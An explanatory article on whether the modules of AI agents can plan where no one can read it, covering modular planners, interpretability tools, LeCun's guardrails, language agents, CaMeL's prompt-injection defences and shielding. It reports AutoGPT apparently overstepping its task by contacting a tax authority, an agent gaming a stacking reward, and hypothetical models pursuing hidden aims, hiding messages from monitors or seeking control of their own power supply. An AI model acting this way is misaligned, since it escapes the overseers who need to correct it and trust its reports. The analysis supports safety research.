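# Hidden planning inside the modules of AI agents, and what safety by construction can guarantee

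## Modular agents, forward passes and planning

An AI agent is a program that works on a task over many steps, taking in observations, choosing actions and carrying them out through software tools, a web browser or a robot's motors. Some developers train a single neural network to do all of this. Others build a modular agent from separate parts with assigned roles, joined by fixed interfaces. One module might propose actions while another predicts the result of each. Ordinary program code, known as the scaffold, calls the modules and passes data between them. An agent has an explicit planner if one part is meant to produce a plan that people or other parts can read.

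An explicit planner is attractive for safety because people can inspect a plan, and forbid parts of it, before the agent acts on it. But most modules today are large neural networks, and a large network may work out what comes several steps later without writing any of it down. Whether an agent's other modules can still plan when it has an explicit planner depends on what those modules are made of and on what counts as planning, since the word covers several easily confused things.

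### The loop of a modular agent

*AI Agent Systems* (Xu, 2026) describes the common form of the loop that agents run. At step t, the agent receives an observation o_t and retrieves relevant memory m_t. A language model with parameters θ then draws a candidate action from a probability distribution π_θ(· | o_t, m_t). Verifiers check the candidate, and only the checked version reaches the tools, whose results update the environment and the memory. Xu reports an emerging practice of separating the planner from the executor, so that the executor works under stricter permissions and a person can approve high-impact steps.

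Designs with an explicit planner usually add steps between proposal and execution, where the agent predicts the outcome of each candidate and scores it. The computer scientist Yann LeCun's proposed architecture works this way, as do several agents built on language models. *Improving Planning with Large Language Models* (Mondal, Webb and Momennejad, 2023) describes the Modular Agentic Planner (MAP), a design in which every step is visible. It has six modules, each a separate instance of OpenAI's GPT-4 with a prompt that assigns its role and gives at most three worked examples.

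One of their test tasks is a text version of the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. Three lists, A, B and C, hold the numbers 0, 1 and 2 between them. Only the last number in a list may move, and only to the end of a list whose numbers are all smaller. The puzzle ends when C is 0, 1, 2.

| Step | Performed by | In the puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| Observe | Scaffold | Puts the three lists into the prompts as text |
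| Set a subgoal | TaskDecomposer (network) | Names an intermediate position, such as 0 in A with 1 and 2 in B |
| Propose | Actor (network) | Names two possible moves |
| Check | Monitor (network) | Judges each move against the two rules and explains any violation |
| Predict | Predictor (network) | Writes the lists as they would stand after the move |
| Evaluate | Evaluator (network) | Estimates how many moves remain to the goal |
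| Select | Scaffold | Takes the move that leads to the best estimate |
| Decide whether to stop | Orchestrator (network) | Compares the position with the goal |
| Execute | Scaffold | Sends out the finished list of moves |

The scaffold runs the proposing, checking and predicting steps two levels deep. It tries two moves from the present position and two more from each result, which gives the Evaluator up to four positions to score. This is external search, in which ordinary code searches over possible actions and calls a network for suggestions and scores. The scaffold adds the chosen move to the plan and starts the next round from the predicted position. The system outputs nothing until the plan is complete or reaches its maximum length. Each problem took an average of about 43 calls to GPT-4. MAP solved 74% of the three-number problems, compared with 11% for GPT-4 asked for the solution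 directly and 46% for GPT-4 given two complete solutions as examples. Without the tree search, MAP solved 32%.

Networks perform six of the nine steps, and the prompts do not stop them from looking ahead. The Actor's prompt asks for legal moves that help to reach the goal in as few moves as possible, and its worked examples are complete optimal solutions. A network could answer by rule of thumb, but it could also work out what follows each move, and nothing in the scaffold prevents that. The 46% figure is relevant because the network that found whole solutions on its own also serves as the Actor. That role limits how the scaffold uses the network's output, but not what the network computes. The designers divided the work to improve planning, not for safety. According to the later journal version, *A brain-inspired agentic architecture to improve planning with LLMs*, language models can often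 perform the separate functions in isolation but struggle to coordinate them to reach a goal.

Other agents write an explicit plan but separate planning from acting even less. In *DeepPlanner*, Fan, Yao and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to write a research plan between special tags before it searched the web. They describe these plans as interpretable and verifiable. But a single network writes the plan, the search requests and the answer. During training, half of the reward depended on the right format and half on the right answer, and the reward fell to zero if the first plan was missing. Neither half depended on whether the searches followed the plan. The design therefore does not guarantee that the plan governs the later searches or the answer.

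### A planner made of rules

*AEROS* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) presents a robot architecture whose planner, in the tested version, contains no neural network. A simulated robot arm makes dumplings, cleans a table or fetches an object. The planner is a short program that looks up yes-or-no facts about the world and lists the steps still needed. For dumplings, it adds a preparation step if the dough or the filling is not on the workspace, and a realignment step if the wrapper is out of line and the dumpling is still open. Wrapping and boiling come next. The program runs again after each step, and the same facts always produce the same plan.

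Qin and colleagues print these rules, so anyone can check them line by line, which no one can do with GPT-4's parameters. Such a check shows that the line routing instructions to the table-cleaning planner, read literally as Python, would accept every instruction that does not mention dumplings, so a request to fetch something would result in a wiped table. The line is probably shorthand, since the fetching task worked in the experiments.

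Hidden planning is ruled out only in the planner, and only while the planner uses rules. A language model can take the place of those rules, and the rest of the system would treat it as a black box. The installable packages that supply the robot's skills may also contain models. If a robot has a rule-based planner and a learned grasping skill, people can inspect its plan but not the lower-level network that controls its grasp.

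### Guarantees by construction and test results

AEROS also has a filter that checks each skill against a set of permissions before the skill runs. The filter made no mistakes in 1,800 checks on a mix of permitted and forbidden requests. Qin and colleagues explain that this result is "deterministic by construction" because the filter consists of rules, so the trials only tested whether the code implements the rules correctly.

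A by-construction guarantee is a property that, under stated assumptions, follows from how a system is built, whatever its trained parts have learned. The filter's guarantee assumes that its code is correct and that every action passes through it. It also assumes that the permissions forbid the right things, which correct code cannot ensure.

The robot's success rate is a different kind of claim because it describes only the conditions tested and can change under others. AEROS completed all 100 trials of each task, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 96.3% to 100% under the conditions that Qin and colleagues chose. When they raised the chance of each skill failing to 90%, average success dropped to 82.3%, but the filter would have blocked the same requests in both settings.

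MAP has properties of both kinds. In the three-number puzzle, the ten-move limit on plans holds by construction, because the loop that builds the plan stops there regardless of what GPT-4 writes. MAP with GPT-4 also proposed no illegal moves in the puzzle, but the Monitor does not guarantee this. It is a network that can misjudge a move, and if ten exchanges yield no approved move, the scaffold uses the Actor's last proposal anyway. Mondal and colleagues did find illegal moves under other conditions, at a rate of 2% with the smaller model Llama3-70B in place of GPT-4, and 1% on one of their navigation tasks. A few lines of code that tested each move against the two rules and blocked any that failed would have guaranteed legality.

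### What happens in a forward pass

None of this applies inside a module. A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each input token into a long list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers. Gemma-2-2B, a small model from Google, has 26 layers. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues, 2025) calls the list at position t after layer ℓ a hidden activation and writes it as h_t^ℓ, a vector of d numbers. Each layer computes the new activation at a position from the previous layer's activations at that position and earlier ones. After the last layer, the network converts the activation at the final position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Ordinary code then picks one token, appends it to the text, and runs the network again. Each run from input to output is called a forward pass.

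The layers pass only numbers to each other, so there is no readable record of the steps between input and output, and developers can't switch one on. Whatever the network has computed by the middle layers is a pattern in a vector, and nobody decided beforehand what that pattern should mean.

A chain of thought, the reasoning that a language model writes out before it answers, changes this in part. It spreads a computation over many forward passes and leaves text that people can read. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) contrasts this with latent planning, which takes place entirely in a network's activations (other papers define the term more strictly or more loosely). MAP contains examples of both styles. Its Monitor writes out its check of each rule, while its Actor is prompted to give only two moves. Even the Monitor's text is an incomplete record, because each token comes from a forward pass that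 people can't read. And because later positions can draw on the activations at earlier ones, a network can carry an intermediate result from token to token without putting it into words.

### Prediction, look-ahead, search and planning

A network predicts a later event if it carries information about that event, whether or not the information affects what the network does now. For example, a network that has read "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" as the first line of a couplet may represent that a word rhyming with "grab it" is coming, and still write the next few words exactly as it would have without that information.

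With look-ahead, the network computes something about later steps and uses it to choose the present one. Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) found a small case of this in Gemma-2-2B, described in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*. They asked the model for code that sorts a list of tuples by their second element. Partway through the sorting command, the model produced a comma where it could have closed the bracket. One of its internal features already favoured the "1" that the code would need a few tokens later to pick out the second element. When they suppressed that feature, the model closed the bracket, the "1" never appeared, and the program failed its test.

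Search over alternatives requires several candidates, some exploration of where each one leads, and a comparison. MAP does this visibly when it scores four positions and keeps the best. Search inside a network is harder to establish. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues separate "forward-looking" computation from "branch-aware" computation, which keeps several plausible futures available before the model commits to one. They found that language models retain information about correct continuations that the models do not produce. The alternatives are therefore present in some form, but a network could hold two options without comparing them.

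*A review of large language models and autonomous agents in chemistry* defines planning toward a goal as identifying a sequence of actions required to achieve a specified goal. For example, a Tower of Hanoi puzzle might start with 0 and 1 in list A, 2 in list B, and C empty, with the goal of getting every number into C. The shortest solution has seven moves. The first puts 2 into C, and the third takes it out again. Because the third move takes 2 away from where it has to finish, it makes sense only as part of a sequence that clears C for the 0.

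These can occur separately in practice. The rules in AEROS plan toward a goal without search, since they list unmet conditions and never compare two courses of action. The comma in the sorting program involved look-ahead to a single later token, which is hard to describe as a sequence of actions. Nainani and colleagues call it planning because their definition requires only an early representation of a later token that causally shapes the tokens in between. For a modular agent, the choice of word matters less than it may seem, because look-ahead alone is enough to make a module's choice depend on considerations that are not in the explicit plan.

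Hidden planning does not by itself make a module dangerous, because a module can plan without having a harmful goal. Nainani and colleagues describe an experiment by Lindsey and colleagues in which Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku had representations of "rabbit" and "habit" active before it wrote the second line of a couplet about a carrot. It was planning a rhyme. An Actor that works out the puzzle several moves ahead is likewise doing what its prompt requests. A module can also do harm without planning, as when an executor deletes a folder because a web page contained the word "delete". Nainani and colleagues warn that hidden planning could enable a model to pursue unintended goals or conceal its reasoning, and this is the reason to look for it. But finding that a module looks ahead shows only that the agent does some planning outside the readable plan, and separate evidence is needed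 to establish what that planning is for.

### Tools for looking inside a network

Researchers have to examine activations to tell prediction from look-ahead, or look-ahead from search, and most use some combination of the same few methods.

A probe is a small classifier, often linear, that a researcher trains to read a given fact from a network's activations, for instance whether a line of verse will end in "rabbit". If the probe works on new examples, the information is available in the activations. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues point out that the network may not use that information, and that a powerful probe may have computed the answer itself rather than read it from the activations.

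An ablation tests whether a network uses an activation, or a component of it, by setting it to zero or to an average value and observing the effect on the output. Nainani and colleagues instead looked for the smallest set of internal features that could recover at least 60% of the network's original prediction for one token when all other features were set to zero. The sets they found still had 20,000 to 30,000 features.

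In activation patching, a researcher runs a network on two inputs, such as couplets whose first lines end in different words, and replaces an activation in the second run with the corresponding one from the first. If the second run's output then shifts toward the first run's, the copied activation carried information that the network uses.

A single number in an activation rarely has a meaning of its own, so researchers look for sparse features that do. A sparse autoencoder is an auxiliary network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a much larger dictionary. People can often name what a direction represents, such as a word or a sound. The logit lens helps them do this by showing which output tokens the direction makes more likely.

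Steering adds or subtracts a direction of this kind during the forward pass to strengthen or weaken what it represents. Suppressing the "rabbit" features in Claude 3.5 Haiku changed an ending about "a starving rabbit" into one about "a powerful habit". If the steering is too strong, the output becomes nonsense. Nainani and colleagues do not count such cases as planning, because the intervention may have removed a plan or may only have damaged the network.

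## The argument that an explicit planner makes an agent safer

If an agent's plan determines what the agent does, people who can read and restrict the plan can control the agent. Two well-known arguments make this kind of claim about very different designs. In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, LeCun (2022) proposed an agent that searches for actions, guided by built-in cost functions. In *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe*, the philosophers Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini favour agents that store their goals, beliefs and plans as English sentences.

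### LeCun's search under guardrails

LeCun's agent has six modules, described in slides for a colloquium (LeCun, 2022). The perception module estimates the state of the world, and the world model predicts future states. The cost module measures the agent's "discomfort" as a number, and the actor looks for a sequence of actions that keeps this number low. A short-term memory stores past states with their costs, and a configurator adjusts the other modules to the task.

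Course slides from the engineering college Rose-Hulman (2024) describe two ways of running this design. In Mode-1, the agent acts directly on what it perceives, possibly after consulting its memory. In Mode-2, it plans. The actor proposes a sequence of actions, and the world model predicts the state after each one using the rule s[t+1] = Pred(s[t], a[t]). The cost module scores every predicted state, the actor searches for the sequence with the lowest total cost, and the agent carries out the first action or the first few.

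LeCun (2026), in *World Models*, the slides of a lecture at Brown University, splits the cost in two. A task cost C measures how far the final predicted state is from the goal. Guardrail costs G₁, G₂ and so on measure how badly the predicted states break safety rules. If Enc turns an observation x into a starting state, the agent has to solve this problem:

choose a₀, …, a_{T−1} to minimise C(s_T)

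subject to G_k(s_t) ≤ 0 for every guardrail k and every step t from 1 to T,

where s₀ = Enc(x) and s_{t+1} = Pred(s_t, a_t).

This formula treats guardrails as strict limits. LeCun calls them both "safety constraints" and "costs", and an agent that just adds them to the task cost can behave differently. Suppose a robot has to clear a dinner table. One plan clears everything but carries a knife past a child, with a task cost of 0 and a guardrail cost of 5. Another leaves the knife and some plates behind, with a task cost of 8 and a guardrail cost of 0. A robot with strict limits chooses the second plan, but one that adds the costs chooses the first, because its total is 5 rather than 8.

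Developers usually make language models safer by fine-tuning, further training that makes good behaviour more likely. In LeCun's agent, a guardrail applies every time the agent plans, even for a task unlike anything in its training. Safety is therefore supposed to come from the design rather than fine-tuning. LeCun lists "controllable and safe" among the properties of the systems his company, AMI Labs, wants to build. He contrasts them with agents based on language models, which he describes as mapping a state to an action with no way to imagine the effects. This description is too sweeping, since MAP predicts the result of each move before choosing one.

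If the limits are strict and the search respects them, LeCun's design guarantees by construction that in Mode-2 the agent never adopts a plan whose predicted states break a guardrail. Mode-1 has no predicted states to check. Even in Mode-2, the guarantee covers only what the world model predicts, which may differ from what happens. The world model works in an abstract representation that it learns for itself, and LeCun considers it an advantage that such a representation can leave out irrelevant or unpredictable details. If the representation leaves out a child who is present, guardrails that depend on it can't protect that child.

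The plan is also less readable than MAP's list of moves. LeCun illustrates a larger plan with a trip from his office at New York University to Paris. An upper level sets the subgoal of getting to the airport, a lower level plans how to get down to the street and into a taxi, and guardrails apply at both levels. LeCun labels these steps in English for his audience, but the agent would represent them as learned vectors.

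Most of the components around the guardrails are also trained. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* divides the cost module into an intrinsic cost, which developers hard-wire and training cannot change, and a critic, which learns to predict future intrinsic cost.

### Language agents that write down their goals

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini define a language agent as one with a large language model at its core and one or more files of sentences that play the roles of beliefs, desires, plans and observations. Their main example is Smallville, a simulated town that Park and colleagues populated with agents running on GPT-3.5. Each resident starts with a written backstory. The scaffold records the resident's observations as sentences, and the language model rates these memories for importance, draws general conclusions from them and writes a plan for the day.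 One resident, Sam Moore, started a day with the goal of running in a local election and spent it asking his neighbours for their votes. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's argument requires only that Sam behave as though he had real desires, so that people can predict him the way they predict each other.

They argue that this design helps with three problems. One is reward misspecification, where developers train an agent on a numerical reward that fails to capture what they want. Popov and colleagues wanted an agent to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one, and rewarded it for the height of the red brick's underside. The agent learned to flip the brick over instead. A language agent would get the instruction in English, and GPT-4 can distinguish flipping a brick from stacking it.

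In goal misgeneralisation, the reward is correct but the agent learns a goal that matches the intended one only in training. Langosco and colleagues trained agents to open chests with keys in an environment with many chests and few keys. When they switched to many keys and few chests, the agents treated collecting keys as a goal in itself. A language agent that has read what keys are for should stop collecting them once it has enough.

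The third problem is uninterpretability, meaning that people cannot tell why a network produced a given output. They can, though, read a language agent's goal and plan in its files. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini accept that the network that writes the plan remains opaque, but they argue that human neurons are opaque too, and we still explain people's actions by their beliefs and desires.

They also illustrate the benefit with numbers. Carlsmith had estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe through loss of control, given artificial general intelligence (AGI), at about 10%. He multiplied four probabilities:

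- 0.4 that safe AGI is much harder to build than unsafe AGI
- 0.65 that some systems then meet inputs that lead them to seek power
- 0.4 that this goes as far as permanently disempowering humanity
- 0.95 that such an outcome would be an existential catastrophe

If language agents reduce each 0.4 to 0.04 and halve the 0.65, the result is about 0.05%. Smaller reductions give 1.9%. Kirk-Giannini later stressed, in reply to a critic, that the claim concerns loss of control, not deliberate misuse.

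Much of the reduction depends on the agent's plans accurately showing what it is pursuing. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini assign a lower chance of disempowerment because people, or weaker AI systems, could easily find a power-seeking plan in an agent's files and disable the agent. Restoring only that probability to 0.4 raises the optimistic figure tenfold, to about 0.5%.

### The premise that both arguments need

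Written out as premises, LeCun's argument goes like this:

1. The agent acts only on action sequences that its search has found.
2. The search rejects every sequence whose predicted states break a guardrail.
3. The guardrails cover the harms that people want to prevent.
4. Each trained module does only its assigned job, so a harmful action shows up as a harmful predicted state.
5. Therefore the agent does not cause those harms.

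And the argument for language agents:

1. People can state a goal in ordinary language, and the language model understands it as they meant it.
2. The scaffold keeps goals, beliefs and plans as text, and the agent acts through that text.
3. People or monitoring software can recognise a harmful plan from its text and stop it.
4. The language model does only what each prompt asks of it, so no other plan is at work behind the written one.
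5. Therefore the agent pursues the intended goal, and people can catch it if it does not.

The fourth premise in both lists, though worded differently, is that each module does only its assigned job, so the readable plan is the plan that drives behaviour.

A scaffold can make sure that an agent's actions match its plan, but not that the language model chose the steps of the plan for the sake of the stated goal. MAP's scaffold enforces this match, and some security designs come with proofs about what may pass between modules. If a language agent is organising a Valentine's Day party and its plan says to book a certain hall, the scaffold can ensure that the agent books that hall, but the language model may have picked it for reasons unrelated to the party.

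The shared premise is also stronger than necessary. It would be false even if MAP's Actor harmlessly looked several moves ahead. The two arguments require only that no module steers the agent toward an outcome that the plan or the guardrails fail to show. In LeCun's design, the guardrails would still check the actions of an actor that privately planned toward some other end. They don't check perception or the world model in this way, because they score the states that these modules supply.

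### Harmful plans in plain view

In *LeCun's “A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Byrnes (2023) criticizes LeCun's argument but accepts the shared premise that every module works as intended. He asks what the agent would then try to achieve. The answer depends on the intrinsic cost, for which LeCun's 2022 paper offers only brief suggestions, such as pain, hunger, curiosity, and pleasure at people's company, praise and joy.

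A programmer might make an agent register hunger when its battery is low. People may not always want to recharge the agent, so a search for plans that keep hunger low will favour those in which the agent controls its own power supply. Byrnes makes the same point about pain and curiosity. All three are examples of instrumental convergence, the tendency of very different goals to make power and self-preservation useful.

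The friendlier drives do not solve this, in his view, because nobody knows how to write them down. He tries to fill in LeCun's sketch by having people rate video frames from 1 to 10 on questions such as whether nearby humans are experiencing joy, or whether someone is praising the robot. A network learns to predict a weighted average of the ratings, and developers freeze it inside the cost module. Such a network might give its highest score to a scene in which the AI has strapped people into beds on a heroin drip and they keep thanking it. The network has to judge scenes far from anything people rated, and the critic has to judge plans far from anything the agent has tried. Worse, because the agent searches for plans that score well, it will tend to find cases where the scores are wrong.

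This last point is also a problem for the guardrails of 2026, which Byrnes was not discussing. A search for plans that score well on its objective within the guardrails will favour plans whose dangers the world model fails to predict, even if no module has a hidden aim.

In the comments on the post, a reader objected that the cost module would receive the world model's internal representation rather than raw video. Byrnes thought this might ease one of the generalisation problems but would make the rating harder, since people would have to label vectors that partly reflect how the AI thinks about a scene. The world model also keeps learning, so its representation may shift while the cost module that reads it stays fixed. Another commenter suggested slowing the world model's learning so that people and monitors could keep up, and training separate networks to translate its states into text.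 Those networks would need checking too, since they are also trained modules. *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form*, a reply named after LeCun's hierarchical world model, suggests further changes to the architecture, which implies that the design needs work before it is safe.

### Whether modules keep to their roles

The shared premise came up further down the same discussion, where Byrnes said he feels entitled to assume one data structure for the world model and another for the critic. Each may be a mess of a trillion numbers, he said, but developers know where it is in memory, what role it plays and how training updates it. A commenter replied that the labels are confusing. In the commenter's view, the actor and the critic probably both learn some planning and some knowledge of the world, and planning can leak into the world model unless developers actively prevent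 it.

The commenter's best point concerns definitions. If an agent acts according to a policy π, its critic should estimate

V(s_t) = E[c_{t+1} + c_{t+2} + … | s_t, π],

where c is the intrinsic cost at each later step and E is the average over what may happen. These later costs depend on what the agent will do, so a critic that estimates them well has reason to anticipate the agent's own actions. The actor, in turn, learns to choose actions that the critic will rate well. Each function refers to the other, and a critic that looks ahead is only doing its job thoroughly.

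Byrnes does not think this is the main danger. He calls a full planner hidden inside the world model an "exotic" failure, which he considers unlikely in this kind of system and possible to counter effectively, though he says much depends on the details. His confidence is about a complete second planner with its own aims, so it does not answer the commenter's point about ordinary look-ahead in a critic. Developers who know how training updates a module know what the training rewards, which is useful, but a network can meet the same target in more than one way.

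### What the stored text means

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini write that a language agent's architecture enforces the functional roles of its beliefs and desires. When they posted a version of the paper online, a reader replied with a deliberately perverse counterexample involving BabyAGI, an early language agent that keeps a queue of tasks. A function could store the opposite of each task and reverse it again when the agent retrieves it. The agent would then work normally while its files recorded the opposite of what it was doing, so English words in a file need not mean what they seem to mean.

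The two philosophers accepted the example and narrowed their claim. They replied that stored sentences need not have their ordinary meanings, as long as people can work out from the architecture how to translate them into what they do mean. The translation is easy in the BabyAGI case, since anyone who reads the wrapper can tell that they need to put a "not" in front of every sentence.

The reply works because the wrapper is ordinary code. If the language model itself used a phrase in an unusual way, the translation would depend on its parameters, and reading the scaffold would not reveal it. Models trained on human text probably use most words much as people do, which is a reason to expect the translation to be simple, but this depends on what the network has learned and has to be established by testing.

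Clear text can also leave open how far an agent should go. According to its user, the agent AutoGPT was asked only to find people advertising tax avoidance schemes, but it then tried to alert the British tax authority.

### A language model with aims of its own

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini do consider a case that directly violates the shared premise. A future model, GPT-10, has developed its own goals and writes a party plan that secretly serves those goals. They think the scaffold makes this very difficult. Nobody tells the model that its answers drive an agent, so it has no reason to mislead and does not know how different answers would change the agent's actions. Its parameters do not change while the agent runs, so it would have to store any plan that lasts longer than one call in the agent's memory, where people can read it.

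They also suggest precautions. Developers could keep GPT-4 as the reasoning core and improve the agent's memory and tools instead. If they do use a stronger model, GPT-4 could grade each plan for danger and halt the agent when a plan fails, or the agent could act only if ten copies of the model recommend the same plan. The last precaution is weaker than it looks, because ten copies with the same parameters may well share the same aim.

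Critics in the online discussion doubted that the model would stay ignorant. If a prompt lists three failed approaches, and each is one the model would naturally have tried first, it is fairly obvious that a loop is running. Developers who want a capable agent will also train the model on the agent's own experience, as Fan and colleagues did with DeepPlanner, which gives the model ample opportunity to learn how its outputs affect what happens next.

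The critics' answer on memory is more troubling, because it means the plan does not have to be stored. A model that derives a plan from a context can derive it again at the next call if the context still leads to that plan. The model only has to choose outputs that keep the context suitable, and the plan then persists across the agent's run without appearing in any file.

This requires the model to do a good deal of reasoning within a forward pass, which gives defenders of language agents a better reply than the model's ignorance. Consequentialist reasoning, or choosing actions by working out what they lead to, may be too long a computation for a network to do without writing down intermediate steps. An agent could then be very capable overall while doing all of its serious planning in text. In an online debate, one participant put the chance that AI will automate research and development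 while its forward passes remain this weak at about 15%. Another thought the chance much higher. Both estimates are guesses, and even weak forward passes would help only if the model did not hide messages in innocent-looking text. The reply may also stop applying, since developers may switch to architectures that pass vectors between steps instead of words.

### Evidence that would decide between them

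Editing an agent's files would show whether the text in them governs its actions. If someone changes a stored belief to say that the hall is closed on the day of the party, the agent should look for another hall. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini make a similar prediction, that the pros and cons GPT-4 lists for a plan would reliably match the changes it would make in other circumstances. Their argument would be seriously weakened if this prediction failed. If it held, the text would at least be affecting what the agent does, though a second aim not recorded in the text could still be influencing the choice of hall.

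Developers could test for such an aim across several calls by having another model paraphrase everything in memory before the next call. If the agent's behaviour then became less coordinated, the exact wording had been carrying information beyond its meaning. This test would miss a plan that the model works out anew from the meaning of its context, because a good paraphrase preserves that meaning.

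The natural test of LeCun's design is to compare the scores the guardrails give predicted states with the scores they would give the states that actually follow. The test has to use plans that the search selected, because the search favours plans that benefit from the world model's mistakes. A world model that is accurate on random plans can therefore still fail on the selected ones.

None of these tests shows what a module computes while producing its output. To find out, researchers would have to keep the written plan fixed, change the network's representation of later steps, and check whether the present action also changes. The comma that Nainani and colleagues traced in the sorting program is already evidence against the strict premise that a module does nothing beyond its assigned job. But the two arguments need only a weaker premise, which that example doesn't contradict because the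 look-ahead served the user's request. Evidence against it would be a case where the look-ahead served an outcome that the readable plan left out.

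## What the interfaces between modules guarantee and what they leave open

Some guarantees about a modular agent rest on the ordinary code between its modules, so they hold even if the modules do more than their assigned jobs. An interface guarantee is a by-construction guarantee about what may pass between modules or out of the system. Engineers have built such guarantees to protect against outside attackers and badly trained controllers. How much a guarantee limits a module that plans privately depends on the guarantee's assumptions.

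### CaMeL's two models and its interpreter

A language model reads instructions and data as a single stream of tokens, so text that an attacker planted in an email or web page can act as an instruction when an agent opens it. This attack is called prompt injection. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) conjectures that persistent attackers will always evade defences that rely on the model to separate instructions from data. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues presented in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), instead controls what each model can see and do.

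Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe the design in detail. A privileged language model reads the user's request and writes a plan, but never sees the data that the plan collects. A quarantined language model reads that data, including anything an attacker has written, but has no tools. The plan is a program in a restricted form of Python. Suppose a user wants to tell Bob when a meeting starts and knows that Bob posted his address in a chat channel. The privileged model might write this:

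```
posts = read_channel("general")
address = ask_quarantined("Find Bob's address", posts)
send_message(address, "We meet at three")
```

An interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the program and makes the tool calls. If an attacker has posted an instruction to delete the user's files, the quarantined model will read it, but the model can only return a value for `address`, and no line of the program deletes anything.

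The attacker could still post a false address for Bob, so the interpreter labels every value with capabilities, which record where the value came from and who may read it. Before each tool call, a short policy function checks the arguments' capabilities and allows or refuses the call. A policy that refuses any recipient taken from a public channel would stop the attack. It would also block the message if Bob had posted his real address, because the policy can check the address's origin but not its correctness.

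CaMeL assumes that the user's request is trustworthy, that the policies forbid the right calls and that the interpreter tracks capabilities correctly. The planner's other inputs have to be trustworthy too. *SPA* (2026) describes a later system, ACE, that hides the names and descriptions of installed tools from the planner, which matters if an attacker may have written one of those descriptions.

### Proofs about information flow

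CaMeL has no formal proof that its tracking works. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) notes that CaMeL's designers call formalisation a "crucial direction" for further work, and reports several leaks in the interpreter. In one, a program sets a variable `rich` to true, then changes it to false unless the user's bank balance is high. CaMeL marks a variable as secret only when the program runs a line that changes it, so when the balance is high, `rich` still counts as public and a later line can send an email on condition that `rich` is true. Another leak comes from a loop outside the interpreter that retries a failed program. Whether a policy blocked an attempt reveals one bit about the secret, and since nothing tracks the loop, a program can repeat this until it has leaked the whole secret.

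Garby and colleagues built a small programming language for agents in which they could prove the missing property, called noninterference. Suppose two runs start from inputs that differ only in their untrusted parts. Noninterference means that the results not marked as untrusted have the same probabilities in both runs. The proof allows one exception, since untrusted data may affect whether a run finishes at all. If μ and ν are the probabilities of the visible results in the two runs, and div is the chance that a run never finishes, then

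½ Σ |μ(q) − ν(q)| ≤ (div(μ) + div(ν)) / 2,

where the sum runs over the visible results q. If both runs always finish, the right-hand side is zero and the probabilities are identical. A computer has checked the proof, which makes no assumption about what the language model writes. It does assume that programmers label the data correctly. It also leaves room for an explicit command that marks untrusted data as trusted, without which some ordinary tasks are impossible.

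### CaMeL on AgentDojo

Several groups have rerun CaMeL on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 tasks in simulated Slack, banking, travel and office settings. *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a rival system, reports that none of 629 attacks on CaMeL succeeded, but that CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 tasks without attacks. Nikolaou and colleagues also ran the tasks without attacks, using Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, and CaMeL completed 49. Of the other 48, 22 failed because the plan did not do what the user had asked, which a better planning model might fix. CaMeL's policies blocked most of the rest.

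Garby and colleagues tested CaMeL with its policies on and off to separate their effect from that of the two-model design. On the banking tasks, CaMeL completed 18 of 48 runs with the policies on and 32 or 34 with them off, depending on the model. Attacks succeeded in none of the 588 completed attack runs with the policies on and in 5 of 622 with them off, so most of the security on this benchmark does not come from the policies. In about two-thirds of the combinations of task and attack, the attacker needs a tool call that would never appear in a plan for that task, so the two-model design is enough to stop the attack.

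Even that protection depends on the plan. In one task, the agent has to read a file and follow its instructions exactly. The privileged model wrote a program with a branch for every tool, so the contents of the file determined which tool was called. With the policies off, this allowed an attack to succeed.

CaMeL gives strong protection against attackers who can reach only the data. It was not designed to constrain the privileged model, which may write any program that the policies accept. Marking the privileged model's output as untrusted would not help, because every tool call comes from its plan and would carry the same mark. Capabilities distinguish values by where they came from, so they do not show whether the planner chose a value to serve a hidden aim.

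### Shields for learned controllers

Shielding gives a similar guarantee for agents that learn by trial and error. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) describes a checker, called the shield, between a learning agent and its environment. The shield either gives the agent a list of safe actions to choose from or replaces an unsafe choice with a safe one.

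"Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding" gives the example of a hot water tank that holds 100 litres and must never overflow or run dry. Between 0 and 1 litre flows out each second, and between 1 and 2 litres flow in while the valve is open. Each time the valve is opened or closed, it must stay that way for at least three seconds. The learning agent has to save energy without being told how the heater's consumption depends on the water level.

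Checking only whether the tank is overflowing now would be too late. If the agent opens the valve, up to 6 litres may arrive before the agent can close it again, so the shield forbids opening the valve above 93 litres. It finds such limits by treating the problem as a game against the environment. It first computes the set W of situations from which some strategy keeps the tank safe whatever the inflow and outflow turn out to be. In a situation g, after an observation l, it then allows

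{a : δ(g, l, a) ∈ W},

where δ gives the situation that follows action a. From every situation in W, at least one allowed action leads back into W, so the agent never gets stuck and never breaks the rule.

The proof assumes that the environment's possible behaviour stays within the limits written into the shield, but it assumes nothing about how the agent learns or what it computes. If 3 litres a second could flow in, the guarantee would no longer apply. The model behind a shield can be coarse, as long as it includes everything that can happen. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) generates this model automatically from the code of a simulated grid world, so users need not write or inspect it. The code of a simulation defines what can happen in it, but a real kitchen or road has no such code.

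Alshiekh and colleagues also prove that their shield interferes as little as possible. It forbids an action only if some environment consistent with the model could then lead to a violation. This benefits a learning agent, which can still improve in any safe way. But the shield also, by design, leaves an agent with a hidden aim free to pursue it by any safe means.

### World model, specification and verifier

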